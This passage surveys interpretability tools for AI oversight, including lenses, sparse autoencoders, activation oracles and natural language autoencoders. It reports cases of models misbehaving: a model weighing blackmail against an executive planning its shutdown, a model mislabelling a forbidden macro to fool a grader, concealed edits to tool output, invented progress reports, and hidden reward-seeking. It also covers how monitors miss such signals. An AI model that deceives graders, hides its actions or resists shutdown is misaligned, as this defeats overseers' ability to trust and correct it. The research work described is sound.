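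The averaging determines what a readout means. For example, Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" by identifying the animal as a spider, though it never writes that word. Strengthening "spider" in the activation should mainly favour the answer "8" on this prompt, but it would favour other words in a fairy tale or a report on pest control. Averaging across passages largely cancels these differing effects and leaves a general tendency to say "spider" at some point. The readout therefore lists words the model is ready to say, whether or not it says them. For this reason, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache call the averaging "the conceptual heart of the method" in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026).

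Gurnee and colleagues checked that a readout reflects the model's readiness to say a word, not a tendency to say it immediately. In a version of Lindsey's test for injected thoughts, they added the direction for "lightning" to the model's activations during the user's message. The model named lightning only where its reply had to identify the thought.

They also compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts, each requiring a known step that appears in neither the prompt nor the output. The Jacobian lens recovered the most steps in every set, although its lead over the logit lens was modest in two. However, it was the worst of the three at predicting the next token in most layers, so next-token accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a lens. Ten passages were enough for it to beat the other two. Once someone has computed the matrices, a readout takes one matrix multiplication per layer, and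 the code is public.

### The J-space

The Jacobian lens assigns every token a direction at each layer, given by the matching row of W_U J_ℓ. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a weighted sum of enough word directions could reproduce any activation at all. Such a sum would explain nothing. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that a sum of only a few word directions v can reproduce:

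h = c₁v₁ + … + c_k v_k, with every c ≥ 0 and k usually at most 25

For a real activation, a program searches for the combination that comes closest. Whatever the combination leaves out lies outside the J-space.

The limit is 25 because, in the layers where the lens works, a median of about 25 word directions can be added to the sum before further ones improve the match no more than random directions would. These word directions account for at most 10% of the variation in activations.

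Dehaene and Naccache argue that 25 probably overstates the number of separate concepts, because several output tokens can describe the same object or scene. An experiment with word lists supports them. After the model had read only "shark", the readout contained "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". When the listed words were unrelated, only about six of the words read so far were present across the layers, and one or two at any single layer. An overseer who finds "whale" in a readout should therefore read it together with the related words as signs of a shared idea, and not conclude that the model is thinking about whales.

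### What the readouts contained

When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply", it wrote only the count. The readouts contained "thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness", which may partly echo the request to introspect. They also contained "halfway" and "done", which are harder to explain as echoes because they appear in neither the prompt nor the output and they fit the model's progress through the count.

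Arithmetic allows a stricter check because the correct intermediate values are known. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", Opus 4.5 writes only 49. At the last token of the prompt, 21 ranked first in the readout at about 71% of the model's depth, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 had to compute 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the readout changed from "arithmetic" to "nine" and then to "seven".

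Readouts are more useful to an overseer when they reveal the model's judgements about a situation. Sonnet 4.5's readouts indicated a bug in code it had only been asked to read. In a safety test, Opus 4.5 searched for recent interpretability research, and an auditing program returned fabricated results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model didn't mention these results in its reply and reported invented research progress instead. From the reply alone, an overseer couldn't tell whether the model had overlooked the results or rejected them. Readouts taken while the model processed the results contained "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison", which strongly suggests that it had rejected them.

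In another test, Sonnet 4.5 has access to a company's emails, which show that an executive plans to shut the model down and is having an affair. "Leverage" and "scandal" appeared in the readouts as the model read about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" appeared when it read the announcement of the shutdown. "Fake" and "fictional" had appeared early in the prompt, so the model seems to have recognised the scenario as artificial before it wrote anything. Erasing words like these two from its activations made it more likely to attempt blackmail.

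A readout can also mislead if the overseer takes one word at face value. In an audit of Opus 4.6, the model replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value and didn't disclose the change. An overseer could mistake the word "hiding", which appeared at the tool call before the wrong output came back, for evidence that the model intended to conceal the change. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the word to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. The word "secret" is better evidence of intent because it appeared immediately after the wrong output.

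The same caution applies to a model trained to please the systems that score its answers and to conceal that aim. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words at the start of its replies, even for ordinary prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a version trained without the aim, and neither appeared with the logit lens. The result is impressive, but Gurnee and colleagues knew which two words to count. An overseer who didn't know them would have had to pick them out of a list made up mostly of words like "chat", "assistant" and "bot".

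### From a readout to a score

Each word direction can also serve as a probe that needs no labelled examples. To measure evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6, Gurnee and colleagues took the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" in the readout and subtracted the average for 100 unrelated words, such as "recipe" and "guitar". They compared this score with the output of an activation reader, a model trained to describe activations in plain language, which had flagged unspoken awareness at 198 of about 94,000 positions. The score separated flagged from unflagged positions with an AUROC of 0.853.

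That is respectable for two words that nobody tuned, but far too weak for an alarm. By the same estimate as for probes, at a 1% false-alarm rate it would catch about 20% of the flagged positions, and only about 4% of its alarms would be right. The reader's verdicts may also be wrong.

Two other checks don't depend on the reader. Rewriting test prompts to look like real use lowered the average score in all 11 sets of tests, and the drop was statistically significant in eight. Of 16 evaluations, 12 scored higher than real coding sessions and ten scored higher than real conversations. So the score responds to signs of artificiality, but some tests score no higher than ordinary use. The score would also rise in a real discussion of novels, because "fictional" is relevant there.

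### What a lens leaves out

The lens can show a concept's full name only if the vocabulary has a single token for it. Sonnet 4.5's vocabulary has none for "blackmail", so the readout in the email test contained the fragment "black", which a reader could easily miss. "Photosynthesis" appears as "phot".

Gurnee and colleagues built a partial remedy, the template lens, for about 12,700 common words. For each word w, Claude writes short passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. The average activation at the end of these passages is μ_w, and the direction for the word is

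t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the activations over all the passages, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant. Subtracting μ removes what all the words have in common, and the inverse matrix reduces the influence of directions that vary a lot anyway. On 126 questions with an unstated step of one to four tokens, the Jacobian lens did well on single tokens and much worse on longer words, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. But the template lens sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and someone has to choose its words in advance.

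Even with a perfect vocabulary, a lens would give only a list of words, such as "spider", "legs" and "eight", without showing how they are related. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 was shown a rule that rewarded even numbers, and when the user then asked for a random odd number, the model answered 42. An auditing program had to decide, among other things, whether the model registered that its answer achieved a hidden goal. The readouts included "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", and the program called its evidence "suggestive but far from conclusive".

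Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Either these layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or the averaged Jacobian is too crude to find it. Dehaene and Naccache had suggested giving the model ambiguous input. Gurnee and colleagues later did this by blending the initial vectors of two country names in varying proportions, and they followed the activations through the layers without using a lens. In early layers, the activation varied smoothly with the blend. From about 38% of the depth, where the readouts become meaningful, it was usually close to one country or the other. Something in the model changes at that depth, so the boundary is less likely to be only an artefact of the lens. The earlier layers may still contain information an overseer would want.

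The most serious gap for an overseer is that the readouts can miss routine computation. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with fixed line widths, it breaks lines at about the right column, so it must track their length. Yet almost no numbers appeared in the readouts for 11 such passages. When the researchers asked about the length of a line in one passage, numbers appeared at 20 positions and the model answered 46. The model used line length in both cases, but the length entered the J-space only when the task required the model to state it or reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a misaligned behaviour could also become so well practised that it bypasses the J-space.

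The absence of a word from the top of a lens's ranking is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, since a probe may still find it. In one comparison, past-tense sentences shifted the output of a tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. A lens can suggest properties that nobody had thought to look for, but it can't replace a probe when the property is already known.

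### Decoding what happens over filler tokens

A lens can help show what the models in the filler experiments compute while their text consists only of dots. In *Reading Between the Dots* (July 2026), Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks applied the logit lens to the open models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. In one example, the model has to add the atomic numbers of two elements, 77 and 35. It fails without filler but correctly writes 112 when there is filler between the question and the answer. The filler text doesn't show how the model got the answer.

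The researchers first looked for where each known correct value appears. On questions of this type, the first atomic number was easiest to read at the first few filler tokens and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both atomic numbers were usually still there but the sum was almost always missing. With ten dots as filler, the sum was among DeepSeek V3's top two numbers in 21.7% of correct cases and 2.0% of incorrect ones. The readouts therefore showed that the model had recalled both facts but failed to add them.

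An overseer wouldn't know the right values, so the researchers also built a procedure that works without them:

1. Run the model on many questions of the same type and record the activation at every layer and every filler position.
2. Apply the logit lens to each activation in the second half of the layers, where it is more reliable. For each token, subtract its average probability at the same layer and position across all the questions.
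3. Add up what remains for each token over all layers and positions, and keep the 50 tokens with the highest totals.
4. Give this list to another language model, the judge, and ask what the first model was thinking about. The judge sees neither the question nor the answer.

Subtracting the average mostly lowers the scores of words that are probable whatever the question. Suppose that at one layer and position, the formatting word "Answer" has a probability of 0.30 on this question and 0.29 on average, while "77" has 0.12 on this question and 0.01 on average. After the subtraction, "Answer" scores 0.01 and "77" scores 0.11, so "77" now ranks above "Answer".

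For one question, the final list began with the Chinese character for boron, "Neptune", "filler" and "93". "5" and "Np", the chemical symbol for neptunium, were slightly lower. A judge that knows some chemistry can infer that the numbers were 5 and 93, the atomic numbers of boron and neptunium.

The table shows the share of questions for which the hidden value was among the top two candidates. For the sums of two facts, both values had to be in the top two. The judges were two Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Sonnet 4.6. The figures cover only questions that the first model answered correctly.

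| Task | Model | No judge (%) | Haiku (%) | Sonnet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a recalled fact to a given number | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8 | 89.3 | 94.3 |
| Add two recalled facts | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2 | 51.1 | 82.3 |
| Add two recalled facts | Kimi K2 | 74.1 | 75.7 | 90.0 |
| Give a letter of a recalled name | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9 | 85.9 | 92.7 |
| Give a letter of a recalled name | Kimi K2 | 62.4 | 83.9 | 90.2 |
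| Solve a chain of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 82.6 |

Recovery ranges from 35 to 85% without a judge and from 82 to 94% with the better judge. In the equations, the hidden value was among the top five numbers 95% of the time, even though it never appears in the prompt. The starting value, which does appear in the prompt, was among them only 22% of the time, so the procedure isn't simply picking up copies of the prompt. Replacing the model's stored results at the filler positions with those from another question shifts its answer towards the other question's, so the model uses at least some of the information in them.

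### How much the judge contributes

A judge could inflate these figures by guessing well, so the researchers gave it lists from the wrong questions. Its accuracy fell to around 1%, which means it needs the right list and can't rely on general expectations about the task.

Two further controls used the sums of two facts, with Sonnet as the judge. Deleting everything except numbers from the lists reduced accuracy on DeepSeek V3 from 82.3% to 36.4%, almost exactly the rate without a judge, so the judge's advantage had come from words such as the names of elements. Keeping those words but replacing the two correct numbers with random ones reduced accuracy to 39.2% on DeepSeek V3 and 28.2% on Kimi K2.

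*Reading Between the Dots* concludes that the judge selects numbers from the list and doesn't generate its own. That is mostly right, but in over a quarter of cases in the last control, the judge named both numbers although neither was in the list. It presumably recalled the atomic numbers of elements in the list. The element names did come from the model's activations, but an overseer who reads "the model computed 5 and 93" should check whether the numbers themselves were decoded or the judge supplied them.

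### Why these tasks are the easy case

Every hidden value in these tasks is a number or a name, and the judge is told to give numbers when the task is a sum. A goal or an intention to deceive has no single correct token, so a judge would have to infer it from related words. These models also weren't trained to disguise what they were computing.

The subtraction also requires many questions of the same type, which an overseer examining one strange conversation won't have. It removes anything equally present on every question, so if a model judged all the questions to be tests, the words for that judgement would be removed too. Even in the intended setting, the subtraction can help or hurt. With dots as filler, it raised Sonnet's accuracy on DeepSeek V3 from 73.8% to 82.4%. With counting as filler, it lowered Haiku's chance of including both numbers in its first ten guesses from 90.6% to 79.1%,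 because the average included numbers.

A better lens doesn't remove these difficulties. The researchers fitted a Jacobian lens to DeepSeek V3 and found that each of the three values was still most readable at the same layer and position. Accuracy changed by no more than two percentage points. The Jacobian lens's advantage is clearest in earlier layers, while these values are easiest to read in later ones. Neither lens can detect a computation that exists only in attention patterns or in directions unrelated to the vocabulary.

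### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder doesn't depend on the model's vocabulary, because it learns its own from the activations. It is a separate network that rewrites an activation h as

ĥ = b + f₁(h)d₁ + f₂(h)d₂ + …,

where each d is a learned direction, or feature, each f(h) is the strength of that feature, and b is a constant. There may be a million features, but only a few have a strength above zero for any one activation. A common way to train the network is to minimise

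‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁(h) + f₂(h) + …)

over a large collection of activations. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many features at once.

The features start out unnamed, so a person or a language model has to look at the passages where a feature is strongest and write a label for it. This takes more work than reading a list of words, but a feature can stand for something that no single word describes.

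Gurnee and colleagues used such features to estimate how much of what a model represents lies outside the J-space. They passed each feature's direction through the Jacobian lens and measured how sharply the scores peaked on a few words. A feature for numerical limits, for example, gave "limit" in several forms and languages, and was active on phrases such as "strictly positive", where the model wasn't about to write "limit". After they set aside features that mainly trigger the next token, at most about 15% of the features at any layer had scores that peaked sharply enough to pass their threshold. Many of the rest handled syntax and bookkeeping. One tracked the variable in a loop that counts down, and another marked the first digit of a page range in a citation. The words the lens gave for them were unrelated to their apparent meaning.

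Most of these features would be of little interest to an overseer, so the 15% figure doesn't mean that a lens misses 85% of what matters. But the examples are a small selection from a very large set, so they don't show that everything outside the J-space is harmless.

Sparse autoencoders also have gaps. They never reconstruct an activation exactly, and the difference h − ĥ has no labels. Training favours features that reduce the error on typical text, so a rare concept may not get a feature. A feature can also merge things that the model keeps apart, which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge could blur their estimate.

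They compared the two methods by giving an auditing program either lens readouts or autoencoder features and asking it to assess 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was computing in six transcripts. The program did modestly better with the lens on four claims and worse on one. That is a good result for a method that needs no training, but the claims came from earlier findings by an activation reader, so the test couldn't measure whether either method discovers things the activation reader had missed.

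## Models trained to describe activations

An activation reader is a language model trained to take activations as input and write about them in plain language, so it can describe how concepts are related, which a lens cannot do. When the model comments on a child's short story, the overseer could give an activation from the reply to an activation oracle, which answers questions, and ask how old the writer seems. The overseer could also give the activation to a natural language autoencoder, which writes free descriptions, and check whether the description mentions a child.

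Descriptions in sentences are easier to use than lists of words but harder to trust. Unlike a linear probe, an activation reader has its own knowledge and can make inferences, so its description may include a correct statement about something the model under study never computed.

### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built on LatentQA, the task of answering open questions about a model's activations, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024. The oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of extra trained weights. Its prompt gives the layer number, a placeholder token for each activation and a question, such as whether the text has a positive sentiment. At an early layer of the oracle, software adds the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder, scaled to the same length:

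h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The oracle then writes its answer in the usual way. Its training set has about a million examples of three kinds:

- 600,000 examples ask for the words just before or after the place the activations came from.
- 336,000 examples are yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, for instance on whether a statement is true or which tense a sentence uses.
- 64,000 examples, from the original LatentQA work, ask about the assistant's instructions. If a system prompt told the assistant to act like a pirate, a question might ask about its tone.

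The researchers know every answer because they have the text that produced the activations. They trained the oracles only on activations from ordinary models, then tested them on the secret-keeping models of Cywiński and colleagues, whose prompts don't contain the secret in plain form. The oracle named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. It recovered the encoded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. It also beat the best black-box method on two of the three kinds of secret. In a further audit, the oracle matched the existing method at identifying the subject of a model's harmful fine-tuning, scoring about 2 out of 5.

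Getting these results took much less work than using the earlier methods, some of which had several hand-tuned steps. For each kind of secret, the researchers wrote two questions and kept the one that did better on a separate set of prompts. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took about ten hours on one graphics processor.

### Natural language autoencoders

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, but nobody knows the answers to the questions an overseer most wants to ask. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for labelled answers by checking each description against the activation it describes. Their autoencoder consists of two models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation in place of a word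 in a fixed prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one under study, tries to rebuild the activation from that description.

If z is the description of activation h, training minimises the average squared error

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖², with z drawn from AV(h),

where AV is the verbaliser, AR is the reconstructor, and every activation is first scaled to length 1. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

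FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's error were 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7.

A language model that hasn't been trained to take an activation in place of a word writes nonsense about it, so the researchers begin with a warm start. They cut off passages of text at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise the features of each passage that a language model would use to predict what comes next. They then train the verbaliser to produce this summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. The warm start alone typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

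Reinforcement learning then trains the verbaliser. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and the reward for each description is the negative of its reconstruction error. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, training makes the first more likely and the third less likely. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's language close to that of the warm start. In the same step, the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to rebuild the activations from the new descriptions. The autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

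The loss doesn't require descriptions to be readable or true. The verbaliser and reconstructor could develop a private code, and in early runs without a warm start, some descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the FVE rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the finished autoencoders for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

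### Unspoken awareness of tests in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used its autoencoder to look for evaluation awareness that Opus 4.6 didn't express. The researchers took transcripts from 16 evaluations and from ordinary use, and chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each. The verbaliser described the activation at each token, and another model judged whether the description treated the situation as a test. The researchers flagged a transcript if at least one of its descriptions did. Two of them checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97%.

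The method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) from coding sessions within the company, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, Opus 4.6 did not mention a test in any transcript.

Nobody can observe directly whether a model believes it is being tested. The researchers therefore made three comparisons in which that belief should differ, and the measure moved as predicted in each:

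- Evaluation transcripts generally had higher rates than transcripts from ordinary use.
- Adding a direction for "being tested" to the model's activations raised the rate on all six evaluations tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate.
- Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests lowered the rate or left it unchanged, although several of the differences were within the noise.

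The first and third comparisons also change the text, so a verbaliser that recognised a benchmark question from its wording could produce the same pattern. Steering doesn't alter the prompt, which makes it better evidence that the verbaliser responds to the model's state. But it partly tests whether the verbaliser can report a direction that the researchers added. Together, the three results support using the measure to compare conditions, but not reading it as a probability. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

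The rule of flagging a transcript for any one of 50 tokens also multiplies small errors. If each description has an independent 0.1% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one in a transcript is

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

An error rate that looks negligible per token could therefore account for all the flags in the coding sessions and those in some of the evaluations with flag rates just above 5%. With 200 tokens per transcript, the same error rate would produce flags in 18% of transcripts. The 4% baseline is uncertain because 2 flags in 50 transcripts are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%.

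Requiring two positive descriptions would cut the false alarms in this example to about 0.1% of transcripts, but it would also miss more real cases. If awareness is detectable at 1% of a response's tokens, a sample of 50 tokens includes at least one such token 39% of the time and at least two only 9% of the time.

On the blackmail test, the autoencoder flagged suspicion of a test in fewer transcripts than the model stated it in. Sparse sampling probably explains part of this, since the responses run to thousands of tokens and the remark about a test takes up only a few. However, even the descriptions of tokens next to the remark didn't mention a test. The autoencoder can therefore miss awareness that the model has just put into words, so a low rate is poor evidence that a model doesn't suspect a test.

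Describing the activation at every token would avoid the sampling problem, but each description takes about 500 tokens to write, which is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried describing the average of many neighbouring activations instead. Averaging helped reveal that a model had invented a fact, because the signs of invention were spread over the whole invented passage, but it hurt the search for Taboo words, which show up mainly at the start of the reply.

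### A false flag and a wrong language

In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros. It used one anyway and set a variable named "No_macro_used" to "True" at the top of its script. According to the autoencoder's descriptions, the model was reasoning about an automated grader and meant the variable to mislead it. The model's visible output contained none of this reasoning.

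The descriptions include a motive that isn't stated in the script. But a person who saw the script would probably guess the same motive, because a false label next to a forbidden macro has few innocent explanations. A verbaliser that had picked up the gist of the script could have inferred it too. The case illustrates what an activation reader can contribute to an audit, but it doesn't show that the motive came from the model's own reasoning.

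The evidence is better for an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes replied in Russian or another foreign language to prompts written entirely in English. In five such transcripts, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the reply well before it began, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian case, they mentioned Russian before the word "vodka", the prompt's most obvious link to Russia, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. A model's activations can't depend on text that comes later, so the descriptions can't have picked up the language from the reply.

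The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixed on the idea that the user's real first language was Russian. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training examples, and they found some in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. It is hard to think of a question an overseer could have asked an activation oracle that would have led to the same discovery.

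### Confabulation

Activation readers often invent details. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli and colleagues (2026) questioned an oracle while Qwen3-32B worked on a puzzle about arranging plates. The oracle's answer was that the model was considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA". For a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, its answer included eggs laid by hens. Answers that weren't wrong were often too vague to check. Of 77 readings across many subjects, 49.4% were generic, such as "The model is uncertain about its calculations".

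An oracle's answer also depends on how the overseer words the question. In oracles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained, simple rewording moved scores by up to 10% in either direction. They compared, for example, asking why the assistant had answered as it did with asking whether it had done so out of ethical concern, which already suggests an answer. Donnelly and colleagues reduced one such effect by asking an oracle whether a model believed it was in "evaluation or deployment", then swapping the two words and averaging the results. An autoencoder receives no question, so a mention of a test in its output is stronger evidence than a yes from an oracle.

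Free descriptions also contain false details. For a passage on Korean historical records, Opus 4.6's autoencoder correctly identified the subject as records of the Joseon dynasty but also named a source that the passage doesn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked many such claims against the text and found that claims about the theme were true more often than names or quotations. Claims that also appeared in the descriptions of several preceding tokens were more likely to be true than claims that appeared once. Deleting a true claim from a description usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to verify any single claim.

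An overseer should therefore look for themes that persist across tokens. This works better for a lasting judgement, such as the model's suspicion that it is being tested, than for an intermediate result that the model holds at only one position. But neighbouring activations share most of their context, so the verbaliser could repeat the same wrong guess across them.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how useful and accurate Anthropic's four public autoencoders are. A judge that saw only a description answered questions about the original text and chose the true continuation from ten candidates. Another judge compared each claim in the description with the text.

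| Model under study | Questions about the text answered correctly (%) | True continuation chosen (%) | Claims unsupported or contradicted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4 | 98.0 | 92.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7 | 96.6 | 83.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7 | 98.2 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 | 99.0 | 76.4 |

The descriptions contain enough information to identify a text, even though the text doesn't support at least three quarters of their claims. The last column overstates the problem for an overseer, because a correct claim about something the model computed but never expressed would also count as unsupported. But many of the errors are inventions. For a sentence giving a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description included the names "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

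The studies disagree about the effect of more training, but neither found that it reduced errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models and found that an index of unsupported claims and writing defects rose with the FVE, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.96.

### Why good reconstruction doesn't make a description true

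Suppose the verbaliser wrote "test" whenever the activation indicated ordinary use, and "ordinary use" whenever it indicated a test. If the reconstructor learned the same swap, it would rebuild every activation as well as before, but an overseer who believed the descriptions would be wrong every time. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves more generally that any consistent relabelling of the descriptions leaves every reconstruction score unchanged, so no score can guarantee what a person will learn from the words. The warm start makes such a complete swap unlikely, but reconstruction scores can't rule it out.

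A description can also help the reconstructor without being true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a sentence can carry enough information to identify an activation while misdescribing what it does. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested this by warm-starting an autoencoder on implausible claims. Denamganaï reports that this autoencoder reconstructed activations nearly as well as the standard version, although a judge found about a tenth as many of its claims plausible.

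Reconstruction can even fail to reward a true and informative statement. Lek and colleagues give the example of an activation that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. Saying that it is horizontal rules out two of the four directions, but left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than before. For activations of length 1, the lowest possible expected error is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description, and here μ is zero with or without the statement. In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor uses the description to help remove noise from an activation, which rewards ruling out directions. On three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported claims.

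Bazzani and Mossing directly rewarded true claims during a short final phase of training. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, but applying the same reward throughout training produced vague, hedged descriptions. The reward also covers only claims that a judge can check against the text, but an overseer needs an activation reader for claims that nobody can check that way.

### The reporter problem

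*Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center, described the underlying problem before either design existed. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People train a second system, the reporter, to use the AI's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can supply correct answers only for cases they understand, where the camera image is enough to determine the answer.

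At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in training. One translates the AI's internal representations into answers. The other predicts what a person watching the camera would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only in cases that people can't judge, such as when a thief has put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. If the AI represents the theft, the first reporter would disclose it, while the second would answer that the diamond is safe. Training may favour the second if translation is harder to learn.

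Both designs of activation reader resemble this set-up. The known answers used to train an oracle come from text that people can read. The autoencoder's warm start trains the verbaliser to write Opus 4.5's predictions, made from the text alone, of what a language model would attend to. Later training pushes the verbaliser's descriptions to match the activation, but Denamganaï's result shows that this doesn't guarantee they are accurate.

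An activation reader can give a plausible account of a model's thoughts by recovering part of the text from the activations and inferring the rest, a problem researchers call text inversion. It can also answer from its own knowledge. Either way, an overseer might believe that the model suspected it was being tested when only the activation reader had inferred this. The opposite error is equally serious: if the model reached an unusual conclusion without stating it, the reader would report the usual one.

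Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser could in principle describe things the activation doesn't encode. They argue that it has less to draw inferences from than a model answering a follow-up question, because it receives a single activation rather than the whole conversation. They also argue that an incentive to describe the activation fully might make the verbaliser report honestly even when the model under study would not. They confirmed their main cases with other evidence, such as the faulty training examples and steering with edited descriptions.

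The first reply is weaker than it may seem. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that the activation at the last token almost surely determines the entire prompt, so one activation can contain everything needed for an inference. In practice, a verbaliser recovers only part of the text, but the theme of a conversation is often enough to guess that the conversation is a test. The confirmations by other methods are more convincing, though they apply only to the cases checked.

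### Tests of what readers add to the text

The simplest check is to give a language model the text without the activations and see whether it does as well. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) did this with the factual questions from earlier studies, such as which currency a country has. For Llama 3.1 8B, a LatentQA reader answered 64% correctly on average, and so did the same model given only the text. For Ministral 8B, the reader scored 61% and the model given only the text scored 68%. Good scores on such questions therefore don't show that a reader conveys anything beyond the text.

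They then fine-tuned models on invented people with invented attributes, so that the answers were in the model under study but not in the prompt or the reader. The LatentQA reader scored zero on all six attributes. They also trained a reader on another set of invented people and gave it activations from a model that had not been trained on them. Averaged over the six attributes, this reader was right 27% of the time, about the same as the 24% it achieved with a model that had been trained on them. Guessing accounts for some of the correct answers, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but the reader's answers barely depended on whether the model under study had been trained on the facts.

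Karvonen, Chua and colleagues responded by trying their more broadly trained oracles on their own version of the test, with 100 invented people. They gave each fine-tuned model only the sentence "My name is" followed by a name. Accuracy rose from about 5% for an untrained reader to about 14% for the oracles of the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The prompt didn't contain the facts and the oracles had never learned them, so some of the information must have come from the activations. These rates are low given that the models could state over 80% of the facts when asked, but some of that knowledge may not have been in the activations for such a short prompt.

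*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) has a cleaner result. It gave identical text to several models fine-tuned from the same original to hide different Taboo words, and used the original model's verbaliser unchanged. For three such models, the descriptions contained three different answers. Text inversion can't explain the difference, because the text was the same. The main reservation is that narrow fine-tuning may leave an unusually strong trace. Jakkli and colleagues found that oracles are good at detecting even very faint steering directions, and a trained-in secret may act like a steering direction.

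The evidence is weaker when the difference lies in the model's situation rather than its weights. Jakkli and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B pairs of problems, one complete and one missing a necessary fact. They spliced neutral phrases from its reasoning on the complete problem into its reasoning on the incomplete one, then questioned an oracle about the activations over those phrases. In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing, and it never identified the missing fact. The activations over those phrases may not have encoded the model's confusion, so the test can't establish whether the oracle failed to detect it or it wasn't there to detect.

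A second test avoids this doubt by comparing the oracle with a probe. It used a small set of responses that didn't mention the user's preference, though in some of them the model had changed its answer to suit the user. The oracle separated these from the rest with an AUROC of at most 0.60. A probe on the same activations reached 0.77, but this score is inflated because the researchers tested the probe on its own training examples. Denamganaï found a similar gap in detecting whether a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer. A linear probe could do this from the activation, but the autoencoder's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and neither an oracle nor the logit lens recovered much of it.

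Bazzani and Mossing report the result closest to the case of the young writer. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age group of a blog's author, the period of an old book and the native language of an essay's writer. They worded each question 32 ways and gave the model either the text or an autoencoder's descriptions of four to eight activations from that text. For almost every wording, the model was more accurate with the descriptions. They conclude that the descriptions bring out knowledge the model has but can't report.

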